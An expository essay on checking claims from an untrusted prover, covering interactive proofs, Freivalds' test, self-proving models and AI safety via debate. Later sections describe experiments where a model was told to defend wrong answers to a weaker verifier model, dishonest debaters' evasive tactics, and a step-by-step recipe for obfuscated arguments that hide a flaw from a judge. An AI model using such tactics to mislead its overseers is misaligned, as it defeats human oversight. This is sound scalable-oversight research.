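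The argument is strong when the checked results are a fair sample. Suppose a mathematician draws 300 of Ramanujan's 3,900 results at random and proves all of them. If more than 1% of the collection were false, her chance of drawing no false results would have been less than 5%. But she must be able to settle every result she draws. If she sets the hard ones aside, her sample supports a conclusion only about the results that are easy to settle.

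Hardy described Ramanujan's work on prime numbers, in his obituary of him, as "Ramanujan's one great failure". Ramanujan found the leading terms of several classical formulas, but his versions were much less accurate than he supposed. For example, he gave a formula for how many numbers in a given range are squares or sums of two squares. Its leading term is right, as Edmund Landau had proved in 1908, but its error is far larger than Ramanujan implied. *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers* traces some of his mistakes to the assumption that all the zeros of the zeta function are real, which leaves out the zeros that the Riemann hypothesis is about.

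Checking a hundred of Ramanujan's continued fractions would have given little warning of his errors about primes. Whether his record was good depends on how one describes the process behind it, which philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. The process was very reliable if described as "Ramanujan's intuition", but not if described as "Ramanujan's intuition about how accurately a formula counts primes". A list of his successes doesn't show which description to use for the next claim.

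Checking more cases of the right kind may not help either. A standard formula called the logarithmic integral overestimates the number of primes up to every limit that anyone has tested by counting. But in 1914 Hardy's colleague John Littlewood proved that it underestimates the number for infinitely many larger limits.

Knowing why a method works can reveal where it will fail. Ramanujan freely used divergent series, sums such as 1 + 2 + 3 + … that do not settle on a value. Hardy thought that mathematicians could ignore modern rigour fairly safely in some fields, but not in the study of primes. *New pathways and connections in number theory and analysis* examines two false identities on a page of Ramanujan's "lost notebook", rediscovered in 1976, and finds that both fail because of divergent series. A mathematician who understood the method could have known to suspect such claims, which would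 have been impossible from a count of Ramanujan's successes alone.

Other mathematicians found these errors because they had proofs to compare them with, and Ramanujan had no motive to be right only where Hardy could check. An overseer who relies on an AI model's record to trust answers that nobody can check may have neither advantage. She then needs other evidence that the model's answers reflect the information it has, for instance from its internal workings.

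When Ramanujan reached Cambridge in 1914, Hardy had to decide how much modern mathematics to teach him. He feared that insisting too much on work Ramanujan found irksome might "break the spell of his inspiration". But some of Ramanujan's results were wrong, particularly those about primes, and Hardy decided that Ramanujan had to learn some parts of modern mathematics.

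## Checking a claim by asking the prover questions

Hardy could test Ramanujan's claims only by proving them himself or by checking how often earlier ones had been right. If the prover will answer questions, a verifier can also ask randomly chosen questions that the prover can reliably answer only if the claim is true. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, called such an exchange an interactive proof. They compared an ordinary proof to one "written down in a book", whose author must answer every possible question in advance, and an interactive proof to one "explained in class". In their theory, the prover has unlimited computing power, and the verifier is a program with limited time that can toss coins.

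Their example concerns the remainders that square numbers leave when divided by a fixed number. If the divisor is 15, and we ignore numbers that share a factor with it, the only remainders are 1 and 4, so 2 is not a square in this arithmetic. Anyone can confirm that by listing the cases, but when the divisor is a product of two enormous primes, nobody knows an efficient general way to tell squares from non-squares without knowing the primes. Suppose a prover claims that 2 is not a square.

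1. The verifier secretly picks a number, say 7, and squares it. Since 49 leaves a remainder of 4, she has 4.
2. She tosses a coin. On heads she sends 4, and on tails she doubles it and sends 8.
3. The prover tells her how the coin fell.

If 2 is not a square, heads always produces a square and tails never does, so a prover that can tell squares from non-squares identifies every toss correctly. If the prover had made the same claim about 4, which is a square, both sides of the coin would produce random squares and the prover could only guess. The chance of guessing 20 tosses correctly is less than one in a million.

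The verifier ends up confident that 2 is not a square, but she has no justification that she could pass on to anyone else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, point out that she could have produced the same record without the prover, because she knew how her own coins fell. A colleague who read the record would therefore have no reason to believe the claim.

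She also doesn't need to trust the prover or know how it works, as long as she can trust her own coin tosses. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no question that a computer can settle with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written justification might have to cover every reply the opponent could make, which could make it far too long to read, but a verifier could still become confident in the answer within a reasonable time by questioning the prover. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power.

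### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

Some random checks need little enough computation for everyday use. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two square matrices A and B means combining each row of A with each column of B. Suppose a prover supplies a matrix C and claims it is the product AB. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to test this without calculating AB. The verifier tosses a coin for each column and writes the results as a list t of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by t, then multiplies A by the result, and compares the answer with C times t. If C is correct, the two always agree.

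For example, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the prover's answer, C, has 51 instead of 50. If t is (0, 1), then B times t is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). C times t is (22, 51), so the verifier catches the mistake. If t is (1, 0), both calculations give (19, 43), and she misses it.

She catches any wrong C at least half the time. Suppose the entry of C in row j and column k is wrong, and hold every coin fixed except the one for column k. Changing that coin from 0 to 1 changes the gap between the two results in row j by the size of the error. The gap therefore can't be zero for both values of the coin, so at least one of them reveals the mistake. A wrong product passes five independent tests with probability at most 1/32.

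For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method of multiplying takes a billion multiplications. One test takes at most about three million, since it multiplies a matrix by a list of numbers three times. Five tests take at most about 15 million, and 20 tests take at most about 60 million. A wrong product passes all 20 tests less than once in a million tries.

The prover has to commit to C before the verifier tosses her coins. If it knew that t would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column.

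### A conference schedule with one conflict

Random checks work much less well on other claims. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a language model that draws up a conference schedule and claims the schedule has no conflicts. The organiser can break this claim into requirements, such as that no speaker is needed in two places at once. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, comparing the two entries exposes the conflict.

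Suppose there are 20 requirements and the schedule violates only that one. A random check misses it 19 times in 20. The chance that n independent checks all miss it is 0.95 to the power n, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. The organiser would do better to read the whole list, which takes 20 checks and is certain to find the conflict. Even if she never drew the same requirement twice, she would need 19 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

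A single wrong entry could make either claim false. A wrong entry in a matrix of a million numbers affects half of all possible tests, while a conflict in the schedule affects only the one requirement it violates. So the form of a justification determines how much work it takes to check, and its length may matter much less. The haulage planner's 10,000-step argument is like the schedule. If one step is wrong, she needs about 30,000 independent random checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

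A prover can sometimes rewrite a justification so that a single error affects almost every part of it, which lets a checker find the error by reading only a small part. In the schedule example, the prover can assign each of the 20 requirements a 0 if the schedule meets it and a 1 if not, then find the polynomial of degree at most 19 that passes through these values. If all the values are 0, the polynomial is 0 everywhere. If any value is 1, the polynomial is 0 at no more than 19 points. The prover writes out its values at about a million points, using remainders on division by a large prime to keep the numbers small. A checker who looks at one of these points at random will miss a conflict less than once in 50,000 times. This is the main idea behind probabilistically checkable proofs, though a real one also needs tests to show that the prover's table follows such a polynomial and matches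 the schedule. In the early 1990s computer scientists proved that any proof a program can check in a reasonable time has a version of this kind, in which the program reads only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The original proof has to be in a formal language, so the method can't be applied directly to an argument in English.

### A verifier who makes mistakes

The human verifier in Zhang and colleagues' model sometimes slips, so their guarantees depend on three numbers for each check:

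- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person does it correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that she does it correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives her an answer good enough to pass.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that she does wrongly, so it passes with probability 1 − c(1 − q). For a Freivalds test that she does correctly 98% of the time, this is 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51.

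The reviewer keeps a running score of the evidence, starting at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, she divides the score by the worst-case figure, here 0.51, which nearly doubles it. She accepts the claim when the score reaches a threshold. If she will tolerate a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, the threshold is 1/0.05, or 20. She rejects the claim at the first failed check, or if she runs out of rounds. In this example, the score is about 15 after four passes and about 29 after five, so she needs five.

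The soundness bound limits the probability that she accepts a false claim to 5%, whatever the model says and even if it adapts its answers to everything she has asked so far. If the claim is false, her score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best. It grows by a factor of 1.96 at most 51% of the time and otherwise drops to zero, so its average never rises above 1. If it reached 20 more than 5% of the time, its average would be more than 1.

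A true claim has to survive every round, so each round multiplies the completeness bound by a times c. If the model always answers well and each check is done correctly 98% of the time, a true claim has about a 90% chance of being accepted after five checks. If the model's answers are adequate only 99% of the time, that chance is about 86%. With 20 checks and perfect answers, it is about 67%. For some tasks, no number of rounds keeps the risks of accepting a false claim and rejecting a true one both acceptably low. The organiser could presumably repeat a failed check before rejecting the schedule, in case she made a mistake, but this protocol doesn't allow it.

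The bounds are especially discouraging for schedules. Zhang and colleagues consider ten sessions with 100 requirements and an organiser who gets each check right 90% of the time. She would need 332 passed checks to reach the 5% threshold. If she can manage only 20 checks, she will always reject the schedule, so her review is perfectly sound but useless.

She may also want to follow up on entries that look suspicious, instead of always drawing at random. The protocol permits this if she fixes in advance how often she will draw at random and the model can't tell which questions are random. But only the random draws have a known chance of finding a conflict. If she makes one in five questions random, she needs 1,663 passed checks. Questions that only ask the model to clarify something add no evidence, though they may help her decide where to look.

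### Several small checks or one large one

Splitting a review into small checks makes each one easier, but it divides the reviewer's effort among them. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a reviewer is more likely to do a check correctly with more effort and expertise, and less likely with more cognitive load, which is how much they have to read and keep in mind. Splitting therefore helps only if the load of each check falls far enough to make up for the divided effort and the extra chances of failure.

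They illustrate this with two 20-by-20 matrices. A person can put all her effort into multiplying them directly with a calculating tool, or divide the same effort among five Freivalds tests. The targets are to accept a false product at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time.

| | Highest chance of accepting a false product | Lowest chance of accepting a true product | Meets both targets |
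|---|---|---|---|
| **One direct multiplication** | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| **Five Freivalds tests** | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Four tests would accept too many false products, and six would reject too many true ones.

This advantage is fragile because the researchers chose the loads. If they halve the load of direct multiplication, it also meets both targets. The 6.2% also comes from assuming that a false product passes whenever the person makes a mistake. Someone who slips while multiplying would usually get a table that doesn't match the prover's and would reject it, so direct multiplication is probably much safer than the bound suggests. The researchers say they compare what the bounds can guarantee, not how often people would really go wrong.

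Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi proposed protocols in 2026 in which a program acts as the verifier, doing the arithmetic itself and asking a person only for occasional judgements, which define what counts as correct. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) notes that these protocols still work if a small fraction of the person's answers are wrong. A tired person is therefore less likely to spoil the check, but the guarantee doesn't cover whether her judgements were good.

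### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues' experiments used only language models, with no human participants. One model, the prover, answered a question and defended its answer, and a second model challenged the defence and gave a verdict. The researchers counted how often the second model accepted the prover's first answer without the prover changing it. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and 513 multiple-choice questions from a harder test called Humanity's Last Exam.

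| Questions | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
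| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On the science questions, the verdicts of the first two pairs were informative. When Haiku accepted Sonnet's answer unchanged, the answer was right 94% of the time, compared with 51% otherwise. The Gemini prover made too few mistakes for a clear result. On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was not useful evidence that an answer was right. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood.

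They also told Sonnet the right answers to the science questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Haiku accepted 12 of the 198 false defences. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could easily be chance. Haiku's rejection of more than 90% of deliberate falsehoods is encouraging, but the experiment tried only two of the possible strategies, all of which the soundness bound covers.

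The simulations don't test the theorems either. The verifier model chose its own challenges, followed no threshold rule, and could accept an answer without asking anything. Nobody knew q, the chance that one of its questions would expose a false claim, so the formula couldn't be applied. The experiments measure how well one model judges another in conversation rather than in an interactive proof. The researchers propose a study in which people check matched claims in the same total time, either all at once or in small steps, with evidence either fixed or supplied on request. Until someone runs such a study, the values of a and c for real reviews remain guesses.

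### Models trained to prove their answers

A person doesn't have to check an answer herself if a program can do it and the model can satisfy the program. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train models to do this. They start from the observation that a benchmark score measures how often a model is right on average, but a student with one algebra question wants to know whether the answer to that question is right. A Self-Proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove it correct to a fixed verifier, a program already shown to be sound.

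One test of the idea used greatest common divisors. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, the model supplies two whole numbers, 1 and −1. The verifier confirms that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 is 53, and that 53 divides both 212 and 159. This is enough because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53. If the model claimed 51 instead, no pair of numbers would pass these checks. The same is true of any other wrong answer, so the verifier never accepts one.

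Amit and colleagues describe two ways to train such a model. In Transcript Learning, the model learns to imitate recorded exchanges in which an honest prover convinced the verifier. In Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, the model writes its own answers and proofs, and training reinforces the ones the verifier accepts. The second method needs no recorded proofs, but it works only if the model can already convince the verifier some of the time. The researchers therefore used the first method to get the model started.

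They trained a small model from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000.

| Training | Right answers | Answers the model proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not tested |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript Learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain Transcript Learning, the model was right about almost every pair but could not prove its answer for nearly four pairs in ten. Showing it intermediate steps from Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the two numbers, closed most of the gap. The model also proved some answers that needed more steps than the training examples showed, so it had not merely learned to copy out the algorithm. The run with verifier feedback took over a month on a single graphics processor, compared with about 75 minutes for each run with intermediate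 steps.

For a single answer, the guarantee is that if the answer is wrong, the verifier will accept it with at most a small probability s, whichever model produced it. Here s is zero, so a user can rely completely on any answer the verifier accepts. When s is above zero, she also needs to know how often the model is right. Suppose a poor model gets one matrix product in 100 right and a user runs five Freivalds tests on each. About three of the 99 wrong products could pass along with the correct one, so most of the products she accepted would be wrong. Having the model retry after each rejection creates a similar risk. If it produces 32 wrong products in a row, the chance that at least one passes five tests can be as high as 64%. With 20 tests per product, both problems almost disappear.

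She learns less from a rejection, because the model may have the right answer without being able to prove it, as was often the case after plain Transcript Learning. The share of answers it can prove is also an average over the kind of questions in its training, so that share may be lower on unfamiliar questions, although the protection against wrong answers stays the same.

Amit and colleagues note that developers have since widely adopted a version of the second method, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, to train large language models. The guarantee carries over only when the program that gives the reward is a sound verifier. A set of tests for code usually isn't sound, since faulty code may pass all of them. Each task also needs its own verifier and, with current methods, its own model. Other researchers train models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow,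 and have tested those solutions on people.

### Claims without a usable check

Interactive proofs apply only to claims that are definitely true or false. "This schedule has no conflicts" is such a claim once the organiser has fixed the records and the list of requirements. "This is the best schedule for the delegates" becomes one only after somebody defines what makes one schedule better than another. Even then, the verifier checks the claim as written, and a person has to decide whether it captures what the delegates want, just as people had to decide whether the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis captured what was meant.

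Each check also needs a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the prover answers. The organiser knows this chance because she has a complete list and draws from it at random. Someone who asks whether a large program is secure against every possible attack has a definite question but no list of attacks to draw from. She can ask a model about the attacks she thinks of, but even if every answer is good, she can't calculate how likely her questions were to expose a flaw if there was one. Most long arguments in ordinary language present the same problem, because a reader rarely knows where the mistakes could be. One proposal is to have a second AI system look for flaws and point them out to the person checking.

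## Debates in which the honest side cannot point to the error

A second AI system needs a reason to look for flaws and report them truthfully. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) tries to provide one by making the two systems opponents. Each answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debaters train by playing against each other many times, as Go programs do, and are rewarded only for winning.

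Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees a single line of argument, not a full comparison of destinations. That line can still be good evidence about the arguments left out, because a debater with a better objection would have used it. Similarly, a novice who can't assess individual moves in Go can watch two experts finish a game, count the score, and learn something about who played better.

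The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

### What perfect debaters could prove

Complexity theorists group questions by the resources needed to answer them. They usually count a calculation as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Exponential time, which may double with each extra digit, soon exceeds what any computer can do. Five classes of yes-or-no questions matter here.

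| Class | Questions in the class |
|---|---|
| **P** | A program can answer them in polynomial time. |
| **NP** | If the answer is yes, there is a proof of it that a program can check in polynomial time. |
| **MA** | As for NP, but the checking program may toss coins and has a small chance of error. |
| **PSPACE** | A program can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |
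| **NEXP** | If the answer is yes, there is a proof of it that a program can check, but the proof may be exponentially long. |

A judge limited to polynomial time can settle questions in P by herself, and she can confirm a yes answer to a question in NP if an AI system gives her a proof. Irving and colleagues show that a debate between two perfect debaters would let her settle any question in PSPACE.

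One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose a debater claims there are 169 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. The rules require it to say how many lie in each half of the range. If it says 95 up to 500 and 74 above, its opponent points to the upper half, which has only 73. The first debater then has to split that half too. After about ten rounds the two disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If the range ends at a number with 300 digits, about 1,000 rounds are enough, though no computer could go through such a range one number at a time. The judge's job is easy throughout, but the opponent's is hard because it must know at every stage which half contains the wrong count.

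Shamir proved that a single prover, with no opponent, can also convince a program of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that his method needs a precise mathematical definition of the question. It doesn't work in general when some steps require asking a person for a judgement, because nobody can write down the rule that the person follows. Debate can still work in that case because the provers compete.

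Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that cross-examination extends the theoretical reach of debate to NEXP. Nobody can write out an exponentially long argument, so a dishonest debater could change its story as the debate moves between parts. Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement. The copy doesn't know where the debate went afterwards, so the debater's only safe policy is to answer according to one fixed argument.

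The judge may not have to read much either. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a calculation in which each step combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the opponent points to a step it says is wrong. For a calculation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify that step and three more to check it. They prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge need only read a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the problem's length. All these results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest opponent can always find the wrong step.

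### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people in all the roles, using physics problems such as one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The first judges they recruited online often paid too little attention or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered five reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the debate problems would still be too hard for them.

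At first, dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, used ambiguous words, and made true statements with misleading implications. The researchers changed the rules to stop each tactic. For example, debaters had to set out explicit claims and pursue one at a time, and they could challenge whether an opponent's claims supported its answer. In cross-examination, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered in the debater's place, because a copy of a person cannot be saved at that point for later questioning.

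The new rules did not stop obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both may know there is one. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Checking individual steps does little to help the judge tell the two arguments apart, because every step in the correct argument is right and almost every step in the obfuscated one is too.

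Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false claim X. It picks a statement B that seems as likely to be true as false, and replaces X with two claims that together imply it. The first is "if B, then X". The second is "if the first claim is true, then X". In formal logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so the first claim is false if B is true, and the second is false if B is false. Someone who doesn't know whether B is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can split both claims again, using new statements, to get four claims of which exactly one is false. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims, and still only one is false.

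The debater looks for a relevant claim that sounds like something an honest person would say and has about an even chance of being true if the debater's own answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such arguments for every physics question they studied. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the evidence that the tactic is available is better than the evidence about how often it would succeed. They also wrote out parts of some honest arguments for comparison. Two of these had about 30 claims each and were less than half complete, and a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to side with the honest debater on it.

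### RSA-2048

Cryptography provides a simpler example. A security company published RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, as a challenge. As far as anyone knows, nobody has found the two primes, yet it is easy to show that RSA-2048 is not prime. If an odd number N is prime, 2 to the power N − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. More reliable tests of this kind work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits.

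Suppose two AI debaters argue about whether RSA-2048 is prime. The honest one says it isn't, and offers the result of a primality test with a proof that the test works. The dishonest one says it is. Any number that is not prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root. In a slightly tidied version of Barnes and Christiano's example, the dishonest debater therefore picks a number X below the square root of RSA-2048 and makes two claims.

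1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor up to X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor between X and its square root.

If both claims were true, RSA-2048 would be prime, so one of them must be false. If the dishonest debater chooses X well, each is equally likely to be the false one. An honest debater that could always tell which claim was false could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, which would take about 1,000 halvings. Always knowing where the error lies is therefore as hard as factoring RSA-2048, which neither debater can do. A debater that guesses has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false claim ten rounds in a row.

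The dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest argument, insisting that one of the several claims in the proof that the test works must be wrong, though it can't say which. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this to fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that checking a proof about primality tests is much easier than factoring a huge number. Someone would probably have found a mistake in the proof by now, whereas the failure to find a factor is only weak evidence that none exists. Barnes and Christiano saw no comparable difference in the physics debates that would help a judge tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

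### What a few random checks can establish

A judge who can't count on the debaters to find a false step can still check steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, 20 random checks find the flaw 2% of the time. But if the conclusion could be false only when at least 30% of the steps were wrong, and it were false, 20 checks would find a wrong step over 99.9% of the time, because 0.7 to the power 20 is about 0.0008. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough that its conclusion would be false only if many steps were wrong. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

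They make the same point using complexity classes. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA. A debater could write out the whole argument for any such conclusion, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read all of it. The hope had been that a debate could justify trust in a far longer argument by following one path through it.

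This restriction would exclude much of what experts know. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more answers than they could support to that standard with an argument a layperson could check step by step in a reasonable time. An expert's concepts make an argument much shorter, as the right definition did for Boolos's inference. A physicist's concepts are harder to pass on than a definition, because her trust in them often comes from solving many problems with them. She may correctly sense that one way of setting up a problem will be messier than another, without having an argument from simpler principles. If someone produced an argument in lay terms, it might be so long and unfamiliar that she couldn't find a mistake in it either.

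AI models also learn much from examples, and some of what they learn may be inaccessible in Christiano's sense. Barnes and Christiano therefore looked to other methods for this knowledge, such as finding ways to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue each case.

### Writing out the whole argument

An honest debater can always find the flaw if its opponent has to write out every step of its argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed this in 2023 with a protocol called doubly-efficient debate.

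1. The first debater writes out all its reasoning, in steps that a person could check.
2. The second debater points to one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step and decides the debate on it.

The honest side can win with little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. It can go through the written steps and predict what a person would say about each one. The judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements, however long the argument is. The researchers have in mind tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and paying lawyers to read every training example would be far too expensive. They extended the method to judges who don't always give the same verdict on the same question, and formalised the theorem for this case in Lean.

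However, the written argument may be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, considers a model that has learned to answer a question quickly, using steps that people can't judge. If the human-checkable version needed the square of the model's number of steps, a million steps would become a trillion. Writing out the short version and expanding only the disputed step would save work, but the opponent would then have to know which unexpanded step is false, which makes obfuscation possible again.

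The post also discusses a possible remedy. For RSA-2048, the honest debater could multiply two primes it has chosen and ask a fresh copy of its opponent whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy says no and the honest debater then produces the factor, the judge learns that the opponent can't really answer such questions. This requires the honest debater to make up questions that look just like the real ones and whose answers it secretly knows. For some cryptographic puzzles, inventing a puzzle together with its solution is about as hard as solving one. A commenter pointed out that the fresh copy might also say that it doesn't know.

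### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the first debater is called the prover and its opponent the estimator. The estimator only has to say how likely each claim is to be true, and no longer has to name the false one.

1. The prover gives its answer to a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger, on average, the more the estimator agrees with it.
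2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the others.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. The prover gains points if this differs from the old one in the direction it named, and loses points if it differs in the other direction. Larger differences count for more.
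5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover scores points in the same way by comparing the verdict with the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and later rounds carry more weight.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give the original claim a probability of zero and each subclaim a probability of 0.9. The prover will most likely choose a true subclaim, so the estimator is wrong about it by only 0.1. If the prover splits that subclaim in the same way, the estimator's next error is about 0.01, and the one after that is 0.001. The prover therefore has very little to gain from obfuscation.

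A dishonest estimator can use the same probabilities against a correct argument. Even if all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can say that one is false and that it doesn't know which. An honest prover can then expose errors of only 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, so it does no better than the dishonest prover did. The protocol therefore works for a correct answer only if the prover has a stable argument for it, meaning one in which small errors about the subclaims can't greatly change the conclusion.

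More precisely, a way of splitting a claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong when each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. If the conclusion needs all ten subclaims, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certain to be wrong. If the claim is that most published studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be faulty to overturn the majority. ρ is therefore 4, whether there are 12 studies or 12,000.

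The researchers prove two main results. First, an honest prover that has a stable argument, and can answer every subclaim in it, receives at least a certain average reward whatever the estimator does. Second, for any prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average reward roughly proportional to how often it is right. A prover that answers 70% of questions correctly can therefore get at most about 70% of the honest prover's reward. The second result doesn't require stability, so lying still gains a prover nothing in cases where an honest prover may lose because it has no stable argument.

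These guarantees have limits. They hold on average over many questions, so the protocol may still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but constructing it requires the right answers, so training would have to find it some other way. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2 to the power 3q, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The theory also assumes that the two debaters have similar abilities. If the prover could locate the flaw and the estimator couldn't, the prover could steer the debate away from it.

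The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who co-wrote the July 2026 version, found and corrected the mistake. According to that version's acknowledgements, the proof assistant Lean exposed gaps in Irving's understanding of earlier versions of the proof.

### Does this solve the original problem?

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post introducing the protocol, Barnes praised the mathematics but said that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. The researcher Jacob Pfau asked why, suggesting that she might already have thought obfuscation threatened only completeness, or might consider the mere existence of a good estimator too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes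 replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, and that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in the original post. Anyone can avoid accepting obfuscated arguments by ignoring every argument that might be one. The difficulty is to do this without also rejecting good arguments that look the same.

She seems to be right about the examples. The proof that a primality test works is a chain of lemmas, and a mistake in any of them would invalidate it. The honest physics arguments also depended on many claims at once. Such arguments have a high ρ, so the protocol offers little advantage over checking everything. Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments. The result about dishonest provers is still an advance, because an honest opponent now needs only about as much computing power as the liar,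 whereas in earlier recursive debates it might have needed exponentially more.

Much therefore depends on how often people and models can find stable arguments. Barnes acknowledges that the honest debaters in her experiments may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, since a claim with six independent sources is still supported if one is lost. But she also gives the example of a model that has learned to translate a language without parallel texts and may have no compact argument for a particular translation. The paper suggests using machine-checked Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

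### A simpler protocol and a limit

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Its opponent then works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If the sensitivity, which equals ρ, is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A person judges the last subclaim.

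Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 answers must be wrong, so picking one at random finds a wrong answer at least about 26% of the time. If the debater had said that only 50 papers did, one wrong answer would be enough to reverse the result, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. With a limit of 4, the debater would lose for relying on such a narrow majority.

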